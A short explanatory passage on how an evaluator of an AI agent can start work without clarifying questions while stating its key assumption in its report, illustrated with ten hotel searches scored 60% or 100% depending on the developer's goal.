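An evaluator can save the developer time by starting without asking questions, and still make its most important assumption clear in its report. For the ten hotel searches, it could report that the agent scores 60% if the requested amenity is essential and 100% if the goal is the cheapest room, and show one of the four disputed runs below the scores. The developer can then see that they still need to choose between those goals. This works only for assumptions the evaluator knows it has made. If the company also forbids hotels above a certain price, but the limit appears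 nowhere in the code or traces, neither score will reflect it.
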